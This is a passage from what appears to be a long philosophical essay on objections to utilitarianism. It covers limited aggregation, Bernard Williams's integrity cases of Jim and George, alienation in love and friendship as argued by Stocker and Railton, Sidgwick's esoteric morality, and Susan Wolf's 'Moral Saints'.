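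Some people will welcome this result, but the same reasoning applies to malaria nets, each of which reduces a child's risk of death only slightly. If that reduction is too small to be relevant to a certain death, the ex ante version implies that we should save one dying patient instead of paying for nets that would prevent thousands of deaths. The ex post version gives a better answer here, because we can be confident that the nets will save many children even though we don't know which.

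But it then seems strange to treat catastrophes so differently. Suppose a government could spend the same money on preventing 50 separate deaths or on reducing the risk of one disaster that would kill everybody. It might reasonably choose to prevent the separate deaths, because it is much more certain to save those lives. It's much less plausible that it should ignore the 100 million people whenever ten others need an operation.

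### The price of giving up the middle position

Most of these puzzles arise because limited aggregation combines three judgements: enough serious injuries can outweigh a death, enough minor harms can outweigh those injuries, and no number of those minor harms can outweigh the death. Changing how we anchor or match claims doesn't remove the conflict, so anyone who wants a principle that never ranks options in a circle has to give up one of these judgements.

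An anti-aggregationist gives up the first and must let a million people become paralysed to prevent one death. Someone who draws a fixed line gives up the second for harms on either side of it, and must accept that one harm just above the line outweighs any number just below it. A pure aggregationist gives up the third and must leave Jones in the transmitter room if enough people are watching. Oregon's ranking of treatments showed that this last problem also arises in practice.

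It may be more reasonable to keep all three judgements and accept that we don't yet have a principle that combines them. We can be much surer that we should help Jones than that our duties must fit a single formula. But this position also has a drawback, because someone who manages a hospital budget has to choose between large and mixed groups every year, and being sure about Jones won't help her decide. A utilitarian can at least give her a method, even if it sometimes leads to terrible results.

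Donors have less at stake in this dispute. Someone choosing between malaria nets and surgery for injured children is comparing deaths with serious disabilities. Most limited aggregationists would add these up just as a utilitarian does. As long as she may count the lives that nets are likely to save, giving up limited aggregation would hardly change where her money should go.

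## Integrity and personal projects

The objections to aggregation apply when some people have to lose so that others can gain. Bernard Williams thought something was wrong with utilitarian reasoning even when no one has to lose. In his half of the book he wrote with Smart, he explained why with two stories that philosophers still discuss.

### Jim and George

Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he finds twenty people tied up against a wall in the square of a small town. Soldiers picked them at random and are about to shoot them as a warning to anyone thinking of protesting against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

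George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job, partly because of his poor health. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. But if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal, which is partly why the older chemist wants George to take it.

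A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot and George to accept the job, and would find both answers obvious. The prisoner Jim shoots is no worse off, since he would have died anyway. Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George but "probably right" for Jim. He objected to how easily utilitarians reach their answers and to what they leave out, not just to what the theory requires in these cases.

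*On the Wrong Track*, a paper on moral psychology, supports this understanding of Jim's case. It cites evidence that most healthy people find such choices hard, while some people with brain damage don't, and that people often feel guilty about choosing to save the larger number. A utilitarian can reply that an obvious answer may still be dreadful to carry out. Williams's claim is stronger, because he thinks Jim would have something to deliberate about even if he had steady nerves.

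### Counting the agent's feelings

A utilitarian could respond by counting how bad Jim and George would feel. This makes little difference to Jim's choice, because even if shooting a man made him as miserable as dying would, nineteen deaths would still be worse. George's feelings might decide a closer case, but Williams thinks that counting them ignores the reason for them. George would feel bad because he believes the work is wrong, and if he treats the feeling as merely unpleasant, like a headache, he has stopped asking whether that belief is true.

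Williams also argues that a consistent utilitarian shouldn't count such feelings at all. If taking the job has the best results, George's guilt rests on a mistake by utilitarian standards. Suppose most people in a country are so prejudiced against a small, harmless minority that they find its presence painful. Counting their pain could justify removing the minority. A utilitarian who ignores this pain because it depends on beliefs she rejects should ignore George's guilt too. She could instead ignore only hostile feelings, but she would then have to explain why hostility matters apart from its effects.

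The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from a dangerously full lifeboat. He saves as many people as he can, but the memory of what he did torments him. According to the entry, a consistent advocate of utilitarianism would have to tell him not to give it a second thought. This seems unfair to utilitarians like Richard Yetter Chappell, who think a loss is still regrettable when a greater gain outweighs it. But Williams was interested in what he called agent-regret, which is regret at having done something oneself. Only the officer can feel this about beating people away, even if a passenger is just as sorry that they drowned.

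### Negative responsibility

Negative responsibility is the idea that we are just as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we bring about ourselves. Williams argues that consequentialists are committed to it because they hold that only states of affairs ultimately matter. On their view, if twenty people are shot, it makes no difference in itself who shot them. So if Jim refuses the captain's offer, then, side effects apart, he acts as wrongly as if he had shot all twenty himself when he could have shot only one.

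Williams accepts that the prisoners' relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths. But he denies that Jim would have *made* Pedro shoot. He says the captain would be lying if he claimed that Jim's refusal left him no alternative.

Many critics of consequentialism would appeal to the difference between doing something and letting it happen. Williams thought this difference important but too unclear to settle such hard cases. He relied more on the difference between a person's own projects and other people's. The plan to kill the prisoners isn't Jim's, yet on the utilitarian view it determines what he must do. On that view, whether George should spend his working life on weapons also depends on how keen another chemist is. If the other chemist were lazy, George might do more good by turning down the job.

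However, other people's plans affect our duties on any sensible view. A lifeguard has more to do when the swimmers are reckless, and Williams didn't think Jim could say that the executions were none of his business. He objected only to the idea that we are as responsible for what other people do as for what we do ourselves. This leaves open how much less responsible we are for what others do, and if Jim ought to shoot, the difference isn't always enough to change what we ought to do.

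### Projects that make up a life

Williams used the word "project" broadly, to include wanting food for one's family as well as fighting injustice. He called some projects "commitments", meaning those a person takes so seriously that she may build her life around them. She might be committed to a person, a cause or a career.

Utilitarians have reason to want people to have commitments. Nobody becomes happy just by trying, and Williams suggested that people who are deeply involved in something outside themselves may be happier than those who aren't. But a utilitarian also has the general project of producing as much good as possible for everyone. When she decides what to do, her own commitments count only as "one satisfaction among others". George's opposition to chemical weapons, for example, affects an action's expected value only through its effects on people's well-being, including his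 own.

This leads to an argument that living as a utilitarian would damage a person's integrity, the tie between her actions and the projects and convictions that make up her life:

1. A utilitarian must be ready to drop any project when doing so would produce more good, even if this is only because of what other people are planning.
2. A person's actions are most fully her own when they come from the projects and convictions she takes most seriously.
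3. If she sets these aside whenever the total requires it, her actions no longer come from them.
4. So living as a utilitarian would alienate her from her own actions.

The third step is doubtful for someone whose deepest conviction is that she should do the most good. If she leaves a job she loves to save more lives elsewhere, she is acting on that conviction. Williams would reply that doing the most good can't be the only thing anybody cares about, because there wouldn't be much good to produce unless people had other projects. But that doesn't show she is alienated from her actions.

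### Competing readings

Philosophers disagree about what the objection is. Scheffler thinks it is that impartial morality makes people give up too much of what they care about. Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, replies that this doesn't fit Williams's examples. Jim and George can keep their relationships and most of their desires, and the problem is how they would have to deliberate if they followed the theory. Marshall seems right, since George would be better off with the job in most ordinary ways. Scheffler's prerogative wouldn't solve George's problem either, because it would only give extra weight to his own loss, and his opposition to chemical weapons isn't based on what he stands to lose.

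The objection could instead be about responsibility, which would fit White's explanation of why utilitarianism seems too demanding. But negative responsibility applies to both Jim and George, so it can't by itself explain why Williams thought only George should refuse. It also has little to do with commitments, since a man with no deep attachments could still deny that refusing to shoot would make him as responsible for the deaths as Pedro is.

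Another reading concerns what utilitarians would have left to promote. Williams wrote that the project of satisfying people's projects would be vacuous if nobody had any others. In a village where each person wanted only that the others get what they want, nobody could do anything for anybody. The example shows that people need other desires, but not that they need commitments. Venkatesh (2022) points out in *Against commitment* that well-being can come from things other than commitments. The villagers might enjoy warm food and a swim, which would give a utilitarian enough to promote.

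Even if people's lives would be much worse without commitments, it wouldn't follow that a utilitarian should let each person keep theirs. It might be best for one woman to abandon the history book she is writing and earn money for malaria nets while her neighbours carry on with their own projects.

Venkatesh himself thinks the objection is a psychological one, that anyone who accepts utilitarianism can't really be committed to anything else. In Williams's sense, being committed to a project partly means not considering it an ordinary option to drop it. Williams described people who find some acts unthinkable, so that doing them would often not even occur to them. Such people needn't be fanatics. George could still be committed to opposing chemical weapons if he signed the contract because someone was holding a gun to his wife's head. But he would have to think about his choice in an unfamiliar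 and disturbing way, whereas a utilitarian would weigh the consequences as usual.

A utilitarian may answer that her theory is a criterion of rightness, and that people will often do more good if they don't think about their commitments in utilitarian terms. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replied that ways of thinking take up room in a person's mind, and that we can't have generous, affectionate people who also do whatever the utilitarian calculation requires. He argued that if we want such people, we must sometimes want them to give the wrong answer, by utilitarian standards, about what is right.

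Williams thought this put utilitarianism under great strain, but the position is at least consistent. We may want doctors to be so unwilling to lie to patients that they tell the truth even in the rare case where a lie would do more good. The theory is more troubling if it implies that much of what people do out of love or conviction is wrong, but that they should remain the kind of people who do it.

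On Marshall's reading, commitments are judgements about what matters ethically. He argues that concern for the overall good is one commitment among others and has no authority to override the rest. A diner choosing between two pork dishes can give up one for the other because either would make a good meal, but a vegetarian who objects to killing pigs can't treat her objection as just another preference about dinner.

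This makes good sense of what Williams wrote about Jim. Jim has a serious reason not to kill and a serious reason to save nineteen people, and he can act on the second without dismissing the first. Marshall also uses it to reject a reading by Sophie Grace Chappell (not the utilitarian mentioned above). On her reading, Williams thinks people have no reason to obey impartial morality when it conflicts with the motives that make their lives their own. Marshall replies that Williams denies only that impartial moral reasons entitle us to ignore our other commitments.

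But Marshall's account of commitments seems too narrow. Williams's examples include commitment to "one's own genius" and to the pursuit of danger, which needn't involve ethical judgement or concern for others. And utilitarians can agree that George's judgement deserves consideration but still insist that he should revise it if the weapons will be more dangerous without him. To answer them, Marshall would have to show that George's opposition gives him a reason beyond any good it does.

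### Clean hands

Someone who refuses to do a terrible thing that would lead to a better outcome may seem to care more about his own virtue than about the people who will suffer. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replied by distinguishing caring about other people from caring about oneself as a caring person. A man may act out of love for Isolde, or because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan. Only the second kind of motive is self-indulgent, and utilitarians can have it too. A utilitarian might abandon someone who depends on him, in the name of the general welfare, mainly because he admires his own impartiality.

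For Williams, people show integrity when they act on what they care about most deeply. He didn't regard it as a motive, or even as a virtue, and people can act with integrity without thinking about it. George can refuse the job because of what chemical weapons do to people. Refusing for that reason isn't vain, but that doesn't show that he should refuse, because the purity of his motives would matter little to the people his rival's weapons might kill.

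### When a project should give way

People can also be deeply committed to terrible things. A man who has spent thirty years running a racist newspaper might feel that closing it would destroy everything he had worked for, but he should still close it. So the fact that a moral theory requires people to act against their deepest convictions can't be a decisive objection to it. If we sympathise with George but not with the newspaper owner, that is because we think George is right about chemical weapons, not only because he cares so much about them.

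Venkatesh goes further and argues that we shouldn't have commitments in Williams's sense, even to good things. Drawing on the socialist tradition, he emphasises how much our projects depend on other people. Birdwatchers need binoculars that somebody else made, and doctors need patients. Someone who won't consider giving up her project for the people who make it possible risks alienating herself from them, and so misunderstanding her own project. Venkatesh thinks she can keep the project as long as she regards it as dispensable.

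This is a good argument for being willing to give up a project when others badly need us to, but it doesn't show that we should do so for any increase in the total good, however small. A doctor could owe a great deal to the people who trained her and still refuse to leave the clinic she founded when the total gain would be trivial. Her refusal in that case doesn't mean she would never leave.

Ashford (2000) argues in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* that integrity worth having commits us to very demanding obligations in the world as it is, on any plausible account of morality, including Williams's own. Suppose a man thinks of himself as someone who would never let a child die to save himself some trouble. If he can easily save children by giving to a charity and never does, his life doesn't match his convictions. Giving might interfere with his other projects, but it would bring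 his actions closer to what he claims to care about.

*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* defends a less demanding view against Ashford. It denies that our duty to rescue a particular person in immediate danger shows that our general duties to humanity are equally demanding. If the man's conviction is only about saving children in front of him, he can keep his integrity without giving to charity. But he then needs an answer to Singer's claim that distance makes no moral difference.

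Ashford thinks no plausible theory can at present remove the conflict between meeting these obligations and freely pursuing one's own projects, and she counts it in utilitarianism's favour that utilitarians admit this. But here, as in her work on contractualism, she argues that utilitarianism would demand less in a better world, which she thinks we could realistically bring about. Much of the conflict in Williams's stories also comes from a badly ordered world. Jim has to choose because soldiers are murdering civilians, and George because a laboratory is developing terrible weapons and his family has no other decent income.

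A better world would help most if the objection were about how much people must sacrifice, since they would rarely have to give up anything important. It would do less to answer Venkatesh's version. Even if nobody ever offered George such a job, as a utilitarian he would still have to think he should drop his opposition to chemical weapons if that would do more good overall. But a condition that hardly ever applies need not weaken a commitment. Many of us are devoted to our work and know we would leave it if our families were in danger, and this doesn't make us any less devoted on an ordinary day.

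## Love, friendship and the impersonal standpoint

A woman who would leave her job if her family were in danger probably doesn't think of her family as something she might also leave for a good enough reason. A utilitarian seems to have to think of her family that way, because her husband and friends are among the billions of people whose well-being she adds up. Critics conclude that a utilitarian can't love anyone properly. They call this alienation, meaning that she is estranged from her affections, or from the people she cares about, because she views them from an impersonal standpoint.

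### The hospital visitor

*The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (Stocker, 1976) gives a well-known example. You are in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits you again. He has come all the way across town to cheer you up, and you thank him for being such a good friend. Smith protests that he always tries to do his duty, or whatever he thinks is best. You take this for modesty at first, but as you talk, you realise he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, perhaps because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more or is easier to cheer up.

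Smith has done nothing a friend wouldn't do, so you must be disappointed by his reasons. To explain why they matter, Stocker considers an egoist who wants only his own pleasure. Love is one of the greatest pleasures, so the egoist has reason to want it. But loving a woman involves doing things for her sake, and he does everything for his own. He can take her to good restaurants and have long conversations with her and still miss the pleasure he hoped for. A utilitarian whose only motive is to increase the total amount of pleasure has the same difficulty. The woman he is supposed to love matters to him as a source of pleasure, and anyone who produced as much would do as well.

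G. E. Moore counted love itself among the things worth promoting. Stocker replies that a man who seeks love because it is good could get an equal amount of it with somebody else. If he wants *this* love, with this particular woman, it's no longer clear that he is maximising anything.

Stocker thinks modern ethical theories leave people with two bad options. If they adopt a theory's reasons as their motives, they will have "a life deeply deficient in what is valuable". If they keep their ordinary motives, they will live with a split between what moves them and what they believe justifies their actions. He calls this schizophrenia, using the word loosely for a divided mind.

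### One thought too many

Bernard Williams gave the charge its most famous phrase when he discussed a case from the philosopher Charles Fried. A man can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Fried defended strict impartiality but thought it absurd to make the man toss a coin, so he looked for a way to justify saving the wife. As Callcut explains, Fried suggested that this isn't unfair to the stranger, because it was luck that the stranger's husband wasn't the one on deck.

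Williams thought a man should need no reason to save his wife beyond the fact that she is his wife, and she might hope so too. If he also has to think that it's permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has "one thought too many".

*Integration and Authority* (Smyth, 2018) points out that Williams's original target was Kantian impartiality. Smyth thinks consequentialists are less vulnerable because they can answer that their theory is only a criterion of rightness. He also believes Williams was wrong to focus on what the husband thinks at the moment of rescue, since most moral theories allow people to act on instinct in an emergency. Smyth thinks the harder problem is whether the husband can fit the theory's justification into how he sees his own life and decisions.

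A utilitarian husband who can save either his wife or a stranger, but not both, may find the choice difficult. The two lives count equally, so his own grief could make saving his wife the better choice. But if the stranger had five small children and he and his wife had none, the children's grief would probably make saving the stranger better. He might save his wife without thinking and then learn that, according to his own theory, he had chosen the wrong person.

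Callcut imagines that the husband is the ship's captain and can save either his wife or a group of stranded passengers. Some defenders of impartial morality say that morality need only be a background condition on love. The husband needn't think about whether saving his wife is permissible, as long as he wouldn't save her if it were wrong. Callcut accepts that it seems wrong for the captain to save her, but doubts that it is realistic or attractive to think that love extends only as far as morality permits.

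He is right that love and morality can conflict. But the captain's case is a problem for nearly everyone, because most moral views give a captain a duty to his passengers. Maximisers face the conflict much more often, because a slightly greater need elsewhere is enough to create it.

### John and Anne

Peter Railton, a consequentialist, took the charge seriously. His 1984 paper *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* describes John, who seems to be a model husband. When a friend praises his devotion to his wife, Anne, John says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so. He says he knows Anne better than anyone else does, so he knows better what she needs, and he has such affection for her that helping her is no great burden. He adds that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love.

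All of this may be true, but Anne could still be hurt to hear it. She might have hoped that "It's Anne" would be part of John's answer. He has plenty of affection for her, but he treats it as one more fact that makes him an efficient person to look after her.

Railton also describes Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved the help after all she had done for Helen, and that they had agreed to stick together. Lisa may find this chilling too, although Helen talks about duties and fairness rather than the general good, so people who aren't consequentialists can also sound like Smith.

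### The paradox of hedonism

Railton's answer begins with someone who wants only to be as happy as possible. This hedonist notices that some people who think much less about their own happiness are happier than he is, partly because they care about friends and causes for their own sake. His pursuit of happiness is making him less happy than he could be, a problem philosophers call the paradox of hedonism.

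Railton argues that a hedonist can escape the paradox of hedonism by separating his criterion from his decision procedure. If he would be happiest living a life in which he seldom asks what would make him happy, he can aim to live that way.

Railton compares him to a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A coach tells him to think less about the score and more about the game itself. He follows the advice and comes to love playing for its own sake. He also wins more often, and he would have given up the experiment if he hadn't. He isn't deceiving himself, because he knows he still wants to win.

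Railton argues that someone can care about a friend for her own sake even if he would stop when caring about her no longer made him happy. He says that doubting this confuses being committed to something for its own sake with being committed to it above everything else. A father can love his wife and his child each for their own sake, although he can't put both first when their needs conflict. His commitment to his wife is direct because her needs give him a reason to act without his having to consider anything further, even though other reasons can outweigh that reason.

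This reply succeeds against the claim that a commitment has to be unconditional to be real. It doesn't show that every condition is harmless, and Railton says that what a commitment depends on probably matters. He leaves it open whether the happiest relationships could depend on the hedonist's own happiness.

### Juan and Linda

A sophisticated consequentialist, in Railton's phrase, wants to lead the life that does the most good but doesn't insist on any particular way of making decisions. He keeps whatever motives do the most good and would try to change them if they stopped doing so. Juan, in Railton's example, seems to be one. When a friend asks why he does so much for his wife, Linda, he says that he loves her, and that after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost part of him. It's only when the friend asks about needier people that Juan says the world is better when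 people can have relationships like theirs, and that people who try to save the world on their own burn out.

In Railton's example, Juan and Linda work in different cities and usually see each other every other week. One week she sounds depressed, so he considers making an extra trip. He could instead send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Juan knows that the well would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt, but he goes to see her anyway.

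Railton concludes that Juan acted wrongly. But Juan may have the best character available to him, because to be capable of staying at home he would have had to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then have become more cynical and self-centred. To see how both can be true, suppose the choice comes up twenty times in Juan's life, and that each trip does 5 units of good and each gift 40.

| | Devoted Juan | Detached Juan |
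|---|---|---|
| The twenty choices | 20 trips: 100 | 20 gifts: 800 |
| Everything else he does | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 3,100 | 2,800 |

Each trip does 35 units less good than the gift would have done, so it is wrong by the criterion. But the devoted Juan does 300 more units of good over his life. A Juan who was just as devoted and still sent the money every time would do 3,800 units of good, but Railton assumes that Juan can't become like that.

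Henry Sidgwick wrote that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what he believes will bring the most happiness. Railton agrees that such acts are wrong when the belief is correct, but thinks a person of ideal character might still perform them. He says that calling Juan's visit to his unhappy wife "not right" means only that it wasn't the very best thing Juan could have done. He suspects that readers who find this verdict odd are also reacting to the sort of man who would stay at home and write the cheque.

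The defence depends heavily on the second row of the table. If detachment would lead to a loss of less than 700 units elsewhere in Juan's life, he should become detached. Railton offers no evidence about the size of this loss, and it surely varies from person to person. Some people work hard for good causes for decades without any close relationships. If falling in love would lead one of them to do less good, Railton's view implies that she should avoid it.

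### Whether friendship can be conditional

Several philosophers think the trouble remains even if a sophisticated consequentialist has all the right feelings. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the kind of relationship people have depends partly on the conditions on which they keep it up. Suppose a salesman has grown fond of a client and enjoys their lunches, but would drop her if she stopped buying from him. His affection may be sincere, but she would be wrong to think of him as a friend. Cocking and Oakley think a consequentialist is in a similar position, because she is disposed to end a friendship when ending it would do more good.

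Woodcock (2010) describes two related arguments in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*. Neera Badhwar thinks justifying a friendship by its usefulness is logically inconsistent with having a friend's motives. William Wilcox thinks it is psychologically impossible to combine Railton's condition with the strong personal commitment that friendship requires. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, replies that all such arguments fail and that reasonable consequentialists have reason to be "tremendously good friends". Card (2004) thinks some critics give friendship too much weight.

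Ordinary friendships have conditions. Friends drift apart when one moves away, and most of us would break with a friend who turned out to beat his children. We also leave a friend waiting at a restaurant if we have to take an injured stranger to hospital, and a friend who resented this would be a poor one. So real friends do sometimes put other things first.

Ordinary friendships are conditional too, but their conditions differ from the consequentialist's. We break with a violent man because of something about him, and when we drift apart from someone, the friendship itself has changed. The consequentialist might have to leave a friend who is as kind and amusing as ever because a charity has found a cheaper way to prevent malaria. It also takes a serious need to make us miss dinner with a friend, whereas the maximising rule applies however small the gain. You would probably think no less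 of a friend who would give you up only to prevent a disaster, but you might if she would do it for one extra unit of well-being.

Elinor Mason argues in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998) that if real friendships are worth having, and being ready to end each one as soon as it stops being optimal would ruin friendship, a consequentialist shouldn't be ready to do that. The consequentialist should instead have a general disposition towards friendship and apply Railton's condition to that disposition. She would then ask whether it is good for her to be the sort of person who has friends, rather than whether each friend is still worth keeping.

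This makes her friends much safer, but it isn't clear when she should reconsider the disposition. Woodcock argues that if she does so often, she is back to calculating and her friendships will suffer, but if she almost never does, she will keep helping her friends even when she could obviously do far more good elsewhere, which is a strange policy for someone who wants to do the most good. She could review her life once a year, much as some donors set an annual budget for giving. Woodcock thinks a middle position is possible in principle, but that nobody has found one that is widely accepted.

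He also notes that extreme poverty changes what can justify friendship. Friends give each other pleasure and help each other grow, but the chance to save lives would often outweigh these benefits. Friendship can still be justified as a way to prevent burnout, because someone who collapses can't help anybody, however great the need. So in present conditions, the consequentialist case for friendship depends largely on how many friends a person needs to keep going, which for some people may be one or two.

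### Caring about particular people

The other main reply is that utilitarians don't need a separate motive for friendship. The utilitarianism.net article *The Alienation Objection* calls this the subsumption strategy and takes it from Richard Yetter Chappell, who holds that each person's well-being matters separately. On his view, "the general good" is only shorthand for the good of Ann, Ben, Cal and everyone else. A utilitarian can therefore visit you in hospital to cheer you up rather than to increase a total, and if somebody else needed him more, he would go to that person for their sake.

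Chappell's answer to Stocker is better than Railton's, as far as it goes. Stocker complained that theories like utilitarianism value love but leave out the person one loves, and Chappell's account includes that person. It also removes the split between motive and justification, because the patient's happiness both motivates the visitor and makes the visit right.

But besides caring about you for your own sake, a friend cares about you more than he cares about most people. If one of Connie's two poison victims were her husband, we would expect her to favour him. Impartial concern for each person, however, gives her equally direct reasons to save him and the stranger.

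*The Alienation Objection* suggests that our concern for our friends is probably nearer to what everybody deserves than our concern for strangers, because we pay close attention to our friends and hardly any to strangers. A utilitarian therefore needn't love her husband less, but ideally she would care as much about eight billion others. Since nobody can do that, she will go on caring more about him. On this view, her partiality reflects the limits of her attention, but her husband may think that caring more about him is what being married to him involves.

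The strategy also doesn't cover hobbies. A utilitarian probably doesn't think stamp collecting has value apart from the pleasure and company it brings, and dwelling on this might spoil it for the collector. The article recommends Railton's approach here, and compares the collector to someone with insomnia who shouldn't lie awake thinking about how important sleep is. Valuing stamps only for the enjoyment they bring isn't sad, so the combination works well for hobbies. But in marriage, it leaves the utilitarian relying on Railton's approach whenever she puts her husband ahead of a stranger in greater need.

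### A theory that people shouldn't think about

Railton's approach requires people to avoid thinking about their own moral theory much of the time. Stocker objected to such strategies before Railton wrote. He imagined an egoist who manages to forget his egoism so that he can love people, but who needs a mental alarm clock to remind him now and then to check whether love is serving his interests. Stocker thought it hard enough to have a personality that one hides from other people, let alone one that must be hidden from oneself.

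The example of the tennis player is a fair reply to this, because he hides nothing from himself. Everybody has useful things that they shouldn't think about too much. A tightrope walker, for example, does better not to reflect on the value of concentrating. But indirectness can go further, and people might do the most good if they don't believe in utilitarianism at all. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory instead.

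In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick accepted a version of this that divides people into two groups. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Suppose a careful utilitarian can see that breaking a certain promise would do some good. If everyone knew that utilitarians broke promises in such cases, people would trust one another less, and those with worse judgement would copy them. On this view, she should therefore break the promise in secret. Sidgwick added that this doctrine, which he called esoteric morality, had better be kept secret too. He thought secrecy would be unnecessary in a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians.

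Williams used the name "Government House" utilitarianism, after the official residences of British colonial governors, for an arrangement in which an elite understands the real justification for the rules while everyone else follows them and believes that they matter in themselves. He thought this would be hard to combine with any respect for openness in public life. He saw a similar arrangement inside a single person who justifies her loyalties in theory and then forgets the theory so that she can be loyal. In his view, she can't regard her own loyalty as a useful device and also see her friends as a loyal person sees them.

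Secrecy can also destroy trust, as another of Stocker's examples shows, although he used it to make a point about honest inquiry. A patient in a psychiatric hospital asks when he can leave, and the psychiatrist says "Very soon." The patient then learns that the psychiatrist tells people whatever he thinks it would be good for them to believe, and nothing the psychiatrist says can reassure him any more. A utilitarian can count this loss of trust as a bad consequence, which gives her a strong reason to avoid secrecy in practice. But she can't rule out deceiving people when she is confident that they won't find out.

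Milder forms of the idea are less troubling. In *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer proposed a public standard of giving that starts at around 5 per cent of income. He thinks people ought to give much more, but he expected the lower standard to raise more for charities because more people would meet it. He explained this in the book, so he was hardly deceiving anyone.

None of this shows that utilitarianism is false. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory can be self-effacing and still be true, because its truth doesn't depend on the effects of believing it. He imagined that Satan rules the universe and ensures that believing the true theory has terrible effects. We would then have good reason to believe something else, but the theory would still be true.

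In a similar example from Railton, a demon punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow Kant's ethics. A consequentialist would then have reason to become a Kantian, and perhaps to wipe consequentialism from human memory. Some philosophers, including John Rawls, hold that people must be able to acknowledge moral principles publicly. Railton replies that a strict requirement begs the question against consequentialists, because it exempts teaching a moral theory from the test of consequences. He is right, but anyone who thinks of morality as terms that people can justify to one another already rejects that test.

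Parfit's argument defends utilitarianism as a criterion of rightness, but it helps someone who wants to live by utilitarianism less. If utilitarianism were completely self-effacing, the people who followed it most successfully would no longer believe it, so they couldn't use it to notice when circumstances had changed and they needed different motives. Railton's Juan avoids this problem because he still believes that he should do what is best.

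If Linda asks her husband whether he was right to come, he can honestly say only that he wasn't, and that he is glad to be the kind of husband who came anyway. Linda may accept this, since she knows that he loves her and worries about people without clean water. If he tells her that he was right because he thinks it would be better for her not to know the truth, he is treating her as the psychiatrist treats his patients.

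## Moral saints and the good life

Someone who devotes her life to doing good might keep her husband and friends but still miss much else. She may have no time for novels or tennis, and may come to think she shouldn't care about them. In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) defined a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. She argued that we have no particular reason to want such a life for ourselves or for the people we love, and said she was glad that neither she nor those she cared about most were saints.

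### The Loving Saint and the Rational Saint

In Wolf's view, a commitment to improving other people's lives dominates a saint's life, and she describes two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint gets from other people's happiness what most of us get from comforts, hobbies and the company of friends, so he gives things up gladly. The Rational Saint wants what everyone else wants but pays little attention to his own happiness because he thinks morality matters more, so he feels the loss whenever he gives something up.

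Both kinds of moral saint have the ordinary moral virtues, such as patience and kindness, to an extraordinary degree, and Wolf thinks this leaves too little room for anything else. One reason is that a man who spends all his hours raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Nobody needs any one of these for a good life, but a life with no such interests seems to her "strangely barren".

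Some interests, such as haute cuisine, would be difficult for a saint even if he had the time. Sarcastic humour involves a certain resignation about people's faults, whereas a saint should look for the best in people and try to improve bad situations. Wolf doubts that a saint could laugh at a Marx Brothers film with a clear conscience. He will have to be so nice that he may end up "dull-witted or humorless or bland".

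A saint could still play golf if a good game would secure a large donation. He might also join a children's baseball team because it was a player short, and discover that he fields well. Wolf accepts that he may enjoy these things, but they are happy accidents, and he can't encourage such skills for their own sake.

### The Olympic swimmer

Any consuming passion narrows a life. An Olympic swimmer may give up novels and the oboe just as a saint does, so perhaps Wolf is only objecting to a lack of balance. A defender of saints could then fairly answer that balance matters no more than all the good a saint does.

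Wolf replies that the swimmer and the saint treat their other desires differently. The swimmer would like to see more of her friends, but she wants to swim even more and decides that it's worth the sacrifice. The saint's desire to be as good as possible "subsumes or demotes" his other desires rather than just outweighing them. He thinks it has authority over the rest, so he gives up his other interests as if obeying an order.

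When the Loving Saint cheerfully cancels a fishing trip, we may wonder whether he ever really loved fishing. The Rational Saint may love fishing but never lets himself do it, and Wolf suspects him of self-hatred or a morbid fear of damnation.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, since some athletes plan their meals, sleep and social lives around their sport. But a swimmer does nothing wrong if she skips a race to go to a wedding, or if she retires, while someone who follows the maximising rule is bound by it for life.

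A utilitarian might object that her theory favours a world full of musicians, comedians and good cooks. Wolf agrees that a world of saints would probably be less happy than one where people pursued many different ideals. But while others are starving, an individual utilitarian may keep only the hobbies that help her stay useful, and she must be ready to drop them. Wolf contrasts her with someone who loves growing roses because they are beautiful and wouldn't give it up for a pastime that produced slightly more happiness.

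### The place of morality in a life

Wolf rejects the assumption that it is always better to be morally better, though she doesn't say that saints do anything wrong. She thinks Mother Teresa was clearly a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn, but that it is just as reasonable to take Hepburn as a role model. From the moral point of view, each of us is one person among many. We can also take what she calls the point of view of individual perfection and ask what kinds of people it would be good to be. In her view, the answer isn't simply "as moral as possible".

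Wolf's argument depends on the claim that some qualities that saints lack, such as wit and artistic skill, are good, and that we are right to admire them. She admits that we find saints unattractive partly because they make us feel guilty, and that our fondness for our own pleasures is no argument against sainthood.

Wolf says that in one sense she isn't criticising utilitarianism, because a perfect utilitarian could have flaws even if the theory were correct. But she concludes that any plausible moral theory must allow for supererogatory acts, and the maximising rule doesn't. Under that rule, everyone who falls short of sainthood acts wrongly. A maximiser could accept the rest of her argument only by adding that people often have good reason to act wrongly, which would make "wrong" a much milder criticism than it usually is.

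### Real saints

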